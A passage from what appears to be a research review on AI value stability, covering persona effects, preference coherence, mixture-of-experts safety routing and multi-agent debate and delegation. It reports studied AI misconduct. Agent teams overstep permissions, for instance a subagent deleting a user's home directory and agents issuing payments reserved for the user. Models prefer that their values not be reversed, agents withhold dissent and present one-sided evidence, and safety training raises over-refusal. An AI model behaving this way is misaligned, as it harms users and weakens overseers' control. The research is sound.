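Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a network to have a good trait, such as helpfulness, sometimes seems to make the opposite trait easier to bring out. They treat the helpful persona (Luigi, named after the video-game character) and the hostile one (Waluigi, his rival) as two parts of a logarithmic pool, and training or prompting changes each persona's weight in the pool.

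For small changes, the effect on the whole is roughly a sum:

log P′(o) − log P(o) ≈ Δβ₁v₁(o) + Δβ₂v₂(o) + …

Here Δβᵢ is the change in a part's weight, and vᵢ is the part's utility for the outcome minus its average utility under the original pool. Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.10, but the model's overall behaviour is allowed to change only as much as a 0.04 rise would change it on its own. Other changes in weight must then cancel the effect of the remaining 0.06. If Waluigi's preferences are the exact opposite of Luigi's, a 0.06 rise in its weight could do this, with the extra weight for both coming from a third part that treats all outcomes alike.

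Lee and colleagues conclude that strengthening Luigi while keeping the model's behaviour nearly the same must also strengthen an opposing part, such as Waluigi. But if another part has the same preferences as Luigi, its weight could fall by 0.10 to offset Luigi's gain, and Waluigi's weight need not change. Their formula allows for this, but they also state a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing part and no other part loses weight. That case is impossible because the weights must add up to 1, so Luigi could gain weight only if Waluigi lost it.

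They also prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small overall change to the model. Identifying the bad persona gives the developer another direction in which to adjust the model. The proof covers only small changes in an idealised model, so developers would need to test the method on trained networks before relying on it.

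### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and the result often reads like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the text. When they adjusted for length, questions followed by answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Changes of perspective were 21 points more common, and attempts to reconcile conflicting views were 19 points more common.

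Gemini identified the voices by estimating how many perspectives each text contained, filling in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, describing its expertise, and assigning every word to one of them. It found seven voices in a task about rewriting a sentence on throwing hatred into a fire. One suggested new wordings, and another objected when the new wordings added ideas that weren't in the original. DeepSeek-V3's text on the same task had only one voice.

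Kim and colleagues checked this method on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check couldn't show whether Gemini also finds several voices when a single author is thinking aloud.

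Two experiments suggest that the conversational style helps the model reason. In the first, the researchers found a feature inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that is active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's text contained more questions, changes of perspective and conflict. Weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

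The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no previous training in following instructions, on the same kind of puzzle. The reward was 90% for a correct answer and 10% for the right format, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common. By step 120, Gemini identified two personas in the text, which referred to themselves as "we". Reconciliation hardly increased, so the perspectives seem to have competed instead of merging.

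Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers also gave some models examples of conversations and gave others examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps, the Qwen model with conversational examples reached 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for the one with single-voice examples. For Llama models of similar size, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

The study measured accuracy and did not measure values. The voices disagree about how to solve a puzzle, but training rewards all of them for the same correct answer. They resemble reviewers with different beliefs about a backup more than reviewers who disagree about how much risk is acceptable. We also can't tell from the text whether separate components produce the voices or one process writes them all, and Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the models simulate a group or a single mind that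 imagines one. To test value stability, researchers would need to ask the same moral or political questions repeatedly and check whether different voices determine the answer on different runs. More debate could easily make the answers less consistent, since Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer.

### Does one ranking fit a model's choices?

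If a network's parts had different values, its choices might fail to fit any single utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models with a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models repeatedly chose which of two outcomes they preferred, with the options in both orders. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility that varies at random around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

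P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted choices better in larger models, and the largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly selected sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles the protection of values in Turner's story, but the models only expressed a preference, and the researchers found no evidence that they actively resisted the changes.

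GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve. People discount the future in this way too, so the model may have learned the pattern from human writing. The fit is therefore not clear evidence that the model contains several parts, even though Jackson and Yariv derived the same pattern for groups whose members differ in patience.

Later studies found more disagreement than first appeared. Wasson and colleagues, for example, found that a single ranking seldom predicted a model's choices in moral comparisons with high certainty. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that much of the inconsistency comes from a mixture of rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway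 car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

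The test assumes that random variation is equally large for every outcome, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it differ. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 8.9. The formula then gives 99% for the first over the second, 63% for the second over the third, and only 75% for the first over the third. This breaks the stricter rule even though there is only one ranking. A genuine cycle, like the one with the athlete, is better evidence against a single ranking because unequal variation can't produce one.

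Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of several rankings, picked at random. They measured the effective number of rankings, so a ranking with little weight added little to this number.

| Model | People to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
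| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

A mixture of rankings often predicted a model's new choices better than a single ranking did. If a model has two moral rankings, its average choice can look stable while individual users get answers based on different priorities. But OLMo 3 needed the most rankings for city populations, where there is a correct order and values play no role. Some of the rankings therefore probably reflect confusion or different ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues say they use the rankings to describe a model's behaviour and make no claim about its internal mechanism. In tests on artificial data, their method became less reliable with five rankings.

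### Different contexts, different preferences

Shard theory predicts that different situations will activate different values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences depend on the task. The researchers gave five models the same choices, such as which of two countries had the more interesting culture, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared every pair of these five settings for six such questions, and in 37% of the 300 comparisons the model's preferences differed significantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and the small Llama 8B was the least, with 15.

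In a second experiment with 50 outcomes, the models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but their rankings within a category changed. The rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A capable model may have a consistent ranking within one setting and a different one in another, so a test in a single setting would make its values look more stable than they are. The changes were also systematic, with all five models moving towards favouring countries of the Global South when writing a video script. But a single process that adapts its writing to the audience would produce the same pattern as several shards, so the experiment can't show which is responsible.

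A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiments with seven models and found that a single utility ranking predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told it that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

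Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they wrote after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Work done for a plainly harmful outcome won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when no outcome was promised. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has preferences that motivate it outside those choices. A part that wins every forced choice may therefore have little influence on an ordinary task.

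### Experts and routers

A mixture-of-experts model has parts that anyone can find in its code. In each layer that uses experts, the router picks the ones with the highest scores for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert, which is zero for every expert it didn't choose. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. Two words in the same sentence may therefore go through largely different experts.

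A mixture-of-experts model combines its experts' outputs in a way that resembles a weighted vote, but the experts are not subagents with opinions, because none of them proposes an answer and they all share one training objective. Having experts doesn't seem to make a model's preferences less stable, since Trhlik and colleagues found no distinctive pattern in mixture-of-experts models.

Behaviour that matters for values can still depend on which experts the router chooses. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied how developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary training can achieve this by changing the experts that produce harmful answers, or by teaching the router to send harmful requests to experts that already lead to a refusal. The second way leaves the experts that produce harmful answers unchanged.

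To find out which had happened in OLMoE, the researchers kept the trained experts but restored the model's original routing. On three test sets, the share of harmful requests that the model responded to safely fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. This was still better than before training, so the experts had changed to some extent, but much of the improvement depended on the router.

Liang and colleagues then tried a more targeted method. They identified the experts most involved in harmful answers, trained only those while keeping the routing fixed, and adjusted the router separately. This version still responded safely at least 94% of the time when the original routing was restored. The targeted experts made up about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. Resetting them to their original state lowered the rate of safe responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts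 lowered it only to 92%.

That comparison partly reflects the method's design, because the crucial experts were the ones it had trained, so resetting them undid most of the training. In a better test, the researchers moved only the repaired experts into the original model, and its rate of safe responses rose from 10% to 74%. A small group of experts can therefore account for most of the improvement, although the router still contributes. The researchers also cite earlier work in which refusals in existing models depended on a small subset of experts.

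The targeted method also made Qwen3-30B refuse more harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive. The model originally refused 5% of them, compared with between 9% and 24% after targeted training and between 50% and 97% after ordinary training. The study covered three open models, all smaller than the leading systems.

The main risk to value stability is a later change to the router. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, mostly by changing the routing, and then trains it again to write better code. If the second round shifts the routing back, the model could start answering harmful requests again although no expert has changed. The company would therefore have to retest the refusals after the second round, even if it had tested them thoroughly after the first.

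## Discussion among the parts: how opinions converge and values shift

Agents in a team, unlike the experts inside a network, can read one another's arguments before they decide. Suppose three agents review the plan to move the customer records. If each writes its review alone, three approvals come from three separate readings of the plan. If the second agent reads the first review, and the third reads both, an oversight in the first can spread, and three approvals may be little better evidence than one that the plan is sound. The same thing happens in every round of a discussion, because each reply becomes part of the next agent's input. Models already share many errors before they communicate. Discussion can add to these, but it can also remove errors, since an agent that has checked the backup log can tell the others what it found.

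### Why talk may not make a group more accurate

*Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as something like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's urn holds six white balls for the correct answer and four black balls for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It hears answers from five neighbours and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. If the neighbours are also right 60% of the time on average, the agent can expect to add three white balls and two black ones. Nine of its 15 balls would then be white, which is still 60%. The paper proves that an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round as long as its belief equals the average belief of its neighbours. Under that condition, any gain over a single agent comes from the vote, not the debate.

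This result holds only on average. In a single run, the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 73% if all five neighbours happen to be right and falls to 40% if all five are wrong. Discussion can therefore bring the agents closer to agreement without making them more likely to be right, and they may agree on different answers in different runs.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about an underlying concept and prove that it can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) suggests improving the simple model by starting with more varied answers, which raises the chance of success before the debate begins, and by having agents state their confidence, which helps if confident agents are right more often. In the urn example,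 if three correct neighbours add two balls each and two wrong ones add one each, the agent's belief rises from 60% to 67%. On a contested question of value, nobody can check whether confident agents are right more often, so stating confidence may only give more weight to the most assertive ones.

### Agents that keep their doubts to themselves

An agent that disagrees with the majority may not say so. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of this silence a group can tolerate. In a large group where almost everyone is wrong, an agent with the right answer nearly always faces a majority against it.

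- With probability c, the agent withholds its view and repeats the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own with probability a.
- Otherwise it speaks up. Its dissent leads some of the others to reconsider, and their dissent may lead it to reconsider too. The net gain in correct agents is γ, which is positive if reconsidering leads to the right answer more than half the time.

Each round therefore multiplies the share of correct agents by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. The correct minority grows only if c is below a critical rate:

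c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical withholding rate is about 55%. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the minority grows by 16% per round at first. If they withhold 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17% per round.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by comparing what each agent told the group with what it answered when told that nobody would see the answer. They don't claim that the private answer is what the model really believes. On three of four sets of tasks, the further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion helped. On the fourth, the relation was unclear. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

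Speaking up did not always make discussion more useful. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private too. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and hold back evidence against it. Turning off their reasoning increased the gain from discussion. When the researchers forced agents using four models to withhold every time, the gain almost disappeared, but forcing them never to withhold helped only GPT-4o mini.

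The theory assumes that there is a correct answer and that agents tend to reach it when they reconsider. On a question of value, they might instead tend to reach whatever position the model already favours. By the same arithmetic, a minority with that position could then win over the majority, however good the majority's reasons were.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Discussion helps most when agents know different things. Suppose four agents are choosing between two buildings for a company. All four know that the first is cheaper and closer to the station, but only one knows that its foundations are cracked. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the shared facts favour the wrong option. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members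 all had the full information.

A poor result could also mean that the agents can't reason well enough. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) separates the two explanations by also giving a single agent all the facts. Anthropic used the same kind of control in a test where groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the groups failed because of how they exchanged or used information.

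These scores don't show whether the agent with the decisive fact failed to mention it or the others ignored it. In most of the tested models, a lone agent with good evidence usually failed to change the group's choice. Mythos 5 was an exception, although its groups still did worse than one well-informed agent.

Listening more readily to a lone voice also has risks. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have noticed that the liar's reports contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic notes that making agents more trusting in general would help with hidden profiles but make them easier to deceive. Since Mythos 5 did well on both tests, the useful skill is probably judging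 each claim on its merits.

### Twenty-five agents on contested questions

The tests so far had right answers, so agents that came to agree could at least be converging on the truth. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) used four topics without a right answer: abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether a country should move to the left or the right. In each run, 25 agents discussed one topic for ten rounds. All the agents in a run used the same small open model (Llama, Mistral or Qwen, with 7 to 8 billion parameters), but each had a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and a starting opinion. Twelve agents started on each side, and one was neutral.

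Another model read every reply and placed it on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The researchers measured the variety of opinions by the variance of these scores, which is 0 if all agents agree and 1 if they split evenly between the two extremes. They also ran the same agents alone, each seeing only its own previous reply. Agents can change their opinions without outside influence, so a study without this control would attribute too much of the change to the discussion.

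The solo agents lost an average of 44% of their variance by the tenth round. The groups lost more:

| Who each agent could read | Average loss of variance |
|---|---|
| Nobody else | 44% |
| About six others, mostly nearby on a ring | 70% |
| About seven others, mostly in its own half of the group | 82% |
| All 24 others | 86% |

In 98 of the 108 group runs, the final variance was lower than in the matching solo run. The count was the same when the researchers used the opinions agents declared themselves. The differences between the networks are less certain. Only the gap between the ring and the fully connected group was statistically significant, and not when the researchers used the declared opinions.

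These groups started evenly balanced, but in 53 runs every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. If the agents had only averaged one another's views, the groups would have ended near neutral. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups but fell to 0.60 among the solo agents. An observer who saw only the last round of a one-sided run would find a confident consensus and no sign that the group had started evenly divided.

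The outcome also varied between runs of the same setup. Fadel and colleagues sorted the runs into five classes, from full consensus to no more loss of disagreement than the agents showed alone. They ran each combination of model, topic and network with three random seeds, which changed details such as the starting opinions of particular agents. All three runs ended in the same class in only 8 of 36 combinations.

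### Three remedies and the time they bought

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to keep opinions apart by changing how agents read and reply:

- Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply before its public one, and tells it to rely mostly on its own view.
- Order-balanced memory-reinforced debate removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back earlier arguments from a side that has almost vanished. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and its opinion changes only if both answers move it in the same direction. An agent that stops changing also has to answer a devil's advocate.
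- Role-grounding reasoning asks each agent to begin with an observation from its own role, and to reason from that.

| Remedy | Average round by which variance had halved | Average final variance | Runs that kept more variance than without a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.84 | 0.113 | – |
| Private Anchor | 3.88 | 0.179 | 65 of 108 |
| Order-balanced debate | 3.95 | 0.226 | 84 of 108 |
| Role-grounding reasoning | 3.64 | 0.187 | 74 of 108 |

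The remedies delayed the halving of the variance by about 1.0, 1.1 and 0.8 rounds on average. These averages leave out the runs in which the variance never halved, but with each remedy it halved by the tenth round in at least 84 of the 108 runs. Private Anchor slowed convergence much more in the agents' public statements than in their private replies, where the variance halved at round 2.85 on average, almost as early as without a remedy.

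Order-balanced debate did best, and runs classed as full consensus or one-sided fell from 53 to 5. But its rule for accepting changes makes it hard for any argument to change an agent's opinion, so the agents may have kept their opinions partly by ignoring good arguments as well as bad ones. It also used the scoring model to decide which changes to accept, so the same model helped run the debate and judged the result.

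A simpler precaution is to record every agent's judgement before any of them reads the others. Between 62% and 69% of the groups' total fall in variance had occurred by the second round. Fadel and colleagues recommend treating anything agents say after that as arguments rather than votes.

### Agents that keep their side when alone

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran a similar experiment with larger models and found that solo agents were much more stable. Ten agents discussed government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, answering a six-item questionnaire after each round. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 to +1. In one version, all ten agents had strong commitments. One, for example, was a climate scientist who thought subsidies were a moral necessity. Without discussion,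 every agent stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds in all five models tested.

When the agents had a discussion, the result depended on the model. The table gives the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions, which measures how far apart they were.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Agents still on their side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
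| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use "alignment drift" to mean the loss of an assigned position during discussion. They repeated each condition only three to five times, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5 is large. Replacing one model with another in the same team, with the same instructions, could turn a lasting disagreement into near consensus.

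Agents with weaker commitments, such as a rural mechanic who is sceptical about electric cars, were less stable on their own. Their opinions started with a spread of 0.47. Without discussion, the spread rose to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. With discussion, it fell to 0.34 and 0.16 respectively. Discussion brought GPT-4.1's agents closer together, while Claude Opus 5's would have converged anyway. When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1's chose others with similar views, and the spread fell only to 0.44. But agents that all started out neutral never split into camps, even when they had this choice.

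### Why the two solo results differ

In one study, solo agents lost 44% of their variance in ten rounds, while in the other they kept their sides for 20 rounds. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. If half the agents soften from 0.7 to 0.5 and the other half from −0.7 to −0.5, no agent changes sides, but the variance falls by 49%, from 0.49 to 0.25. The committed agents also moved when they were alone, by an average of 0.08 to 0.26 depending on the model.

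The solo agents also had different tasks. Those in Fadel and colleagues' study wrote a new argument every round. In the first round, the prompt told them to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, so an agent that was strongly against had to argue forcefully and concede nothing. Later prompts left this instruction out, and the solo agents' variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315 between the first and second rounds, then barely changed. Some of the 44% loss may therefore reflect milder wording rather than a change of opinion.

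In the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, the solo agents wrote no arguments. They only filled in the questionnaire again with their own recent answers in front of them, which probably made it easier to stay consistent. Because this control removed both the other agents and the writing, some of the change that the researchers attribute to discussion could come from writing arguments. Separating the two effects would require running the same models with the same personas in three conditions: answering the questionnaire alone, writing arguments alone, and writing arguments in a group.

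### Values that were missing from the start

An agent can't lose a value that it never expressed. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds of real participants in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Each agent also had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on security) to "self-expression". The agents discussed work, education and social policy in pairs and kept summaries of their earlier conversations.

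A language model then judged which values each agent had expressed. By the stricter of two standards, only 44% of agents running on GPT-4o expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% on Gemma 4 E4B. After that, 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4% drifted, respectively. Agents instructed to be persuasive were especially likely to depart from their assigned values. In a smaller test with 82 agents, removing details such as age, religion and occupation raised the share that expressed their assigned values to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini.

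Atif and colleagues' study probably underestimates drift. It uses an agent's first two conversations, which averaged about ten turns each, as the starting point. If another agent talked it out of a value during those conversations, Atif and colleagues would count that value as missing from the start. Such early change is plausible, since the groups in Fadel and colleagues' study had done most of their converging by the second round. Atif and colleagues also compared the first two conversations with the agent's whole history, which includes those two. With only about six conversations per agent, this overlap makes any later change look smaller.

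Even so, the population's distribution of values changed a great deal. The share of agents with traditional and survival values rose from 10% to 18% with GPT-4o, 37% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20% to between 7% and 13%. A simulated society may therefore not have the mix of values its designers intended, even when the rate of individual drift is low.

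Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured that mix directly. Five agents, each playing a typical person from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria or New Zealand, answered 223 questions from the same survey. The researchers scored the difference between each pair of agents from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. Two agents whose answers were one step apart on every question would score 33 if each question had four options. The most common human answers in the five countries scored 44.07. When each of 18 language models played all five agents, the highest score was 36.12, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that variety was random variation between answers.

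A tester who checks only one agent at a time can miss this lack of variety. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.12) between how much a system's agents differed from one another and how closely each agent matched its own country. If every agent drifts towards the average of the five countries, each may still match its own country fairly well, even though the group has lost most of its disagreements.

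When each agent saw the other four's answers before giving its own, the diversity score fell by an average of 1.27 points. None of the six systems returned to its original level over five rounds. This loss is small compared with the gap of at least 8 points between the systems and humans before any contact. Using different models for different countries narrowed that gap. The best of about 1.9 million combinations scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model, but still about 6 points below the human figure. The agents saw only each other's answers, and might have moved further if they had also read arguments.

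### How the order of speaking changes a verdict

Discussion can also change which values decide a case. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 1,000 everyday disputes to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had up to four rounds to agree on who was at fault. In one format they answered at the same time, then read each other's verdicts and answered again. In the other they took turns, so the second speaker saw the first's verdict before giving its own.

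When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini, whereas Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 conformed the most. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first, and 66% when they answered simultaneously.

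Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the tendency to repeat one's own verdict from the tendency to follow earlier speakers. If GPT-4.1 had already given a verdict, its odds of giving it again were multiplied by 8.3. Each earlier speaker in the same round who gave a verdict multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have chosen a verdict 20% of the time, hearing it from one earlier speaker would raise that to about 70%. GPT-4.1 seems to follow others until it has given a verdict and then stick to it, so a designer who lets it speak first gives its values more influence.

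When all three models took turns, more than 70% of disputes ended in a "not at fault" verdict if GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. The effect disappeared if Claude spoke second. So a team that changed its speaking order between runs could fail the repetition test of value stability, even if every model would have given the same verdict alone.

The researchers also had a language model identify the values in each explanation. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more often to empathy and constructive dialogue. When Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often adopted GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty. GPT-4.1 seldom changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted empathy. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30%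 to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed. These are the values a model cites for its verdict, so a model could also change its verdict first and then adopt values that support it.

Gemini's verdicts changed when its instructions described a debate, even before it read any other agent's response. It chose "not at fault" in about 27% of cases when it judged alone, but in 51% to 52% of its opening verdicts in the debate setting. A developer who tests an agent alone may therefore misjudge its values in a team, even if the other agents' arguments never change its verdicts.

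### Moral judgements that shift in groups

Copies of one model can also reach a judgement that none of them would have given alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds. In some dilemmas, an agent had to harm one person directly to help several others, such as by pushing someone to their death to save five. All six models rated such actions more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80%. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when an agent flips a switch.

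Averaging the copies' separate judgements would not have produced this shift, because the copies all moved in the same direction after they began to talk. Human groups make a similar shift, which earlier research traced to greater attention to consequences. The reasons for the shift seemed to vary between language models, and some models became more willing to break moral rules in general. Keshmirian and colleagues compared the groups with models that judged each dilemma alone, but not with models that reconsidered it alone for six rounds. Some of the shift could therefore come from repeated reflection, and a solo control like the one in Fadel and colleagues' study would show how much.

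Some values may shift more easily than others. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how strongly 56 values in an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B responded to changes in its peers' values. Preserving one's public image and being influential were among the most responsive, while friendship and self-discipline were among the least. As a group, values concerning the welfare of others moved least. Their stability offers limited protection in the dilemmas Keshmirian and colleagues used, because concern for others is a reason both to save the five and to spare the one.

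## Dividing the work: why teams of agents drop goals that each member holds

A team of agents can lose a goal without any member's goals changing. In many teams, the members hardly communicate. A coordinating agent splits a job into subtasks, other agents carry them out, and the coordinator combines the results. If one of the user's conditions never reaches the agent whose work could violate it, that agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still do what the user ruled out.

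### Following one instruction through a team

Suppose a manager asks a team to move the customer records to a new server and clear space on the old one, but to delete nothing until she has approved the move. Her condition can disappear at several points:

1. The coordinator splits the job into copying, testing and clearing space. It tells the third agent to "clear space on the old server" and leaves out the approval, which seems to concern the job as a whole.
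2. A supervisor between the coordinator and the third agent passes the condition on in a weaker form, such as "delete the old files once the copy passes its test".
3. A reviewer compares the deletion script with the subtask. The script does what the subtask asks, so the reviewer approves it.
4. The coordinator reports that all the records are on the new server. This is true, so the manager has no reason to look further.

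Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term "constraint drift" for cases where a rule no longer governs the action that matters, though it may still appear in a prompt or a summary. In one of their examples, a ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". They argue that testers should examine the whole run, because the final answer can look compliant even when an agent has broken the rule along the way.

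*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. To measure how often teams of agents exceed their permissions, the researchers wrote 600 office tasks that reserve certain actions for the user. In one task, the agents may check payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payment before the user approves. The agents have the tools to issue payments, and nobody tries to trick them into doing so.

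A single agent with the full request took a forbidden action in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels in 19.8%. The deeper teams also had more workers (eight instead of two), so depth may not be the only cause. But networks of up to eight equal agents with no supervisor took forbidden actions in less than 1% of tasks, so having more agents doesn't cause the problem on its own. These networks also completed fewer tasks than the supervised teams (86% compared with 97%).

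Xu and colleagues blame coordination rather than weak models, citing a team with a strong lead and weaker workers that overstepped in 12.5% of tasks. But their team made up entirely of the strong model overstepped in only 0.6%, which suggests that the model matters too.

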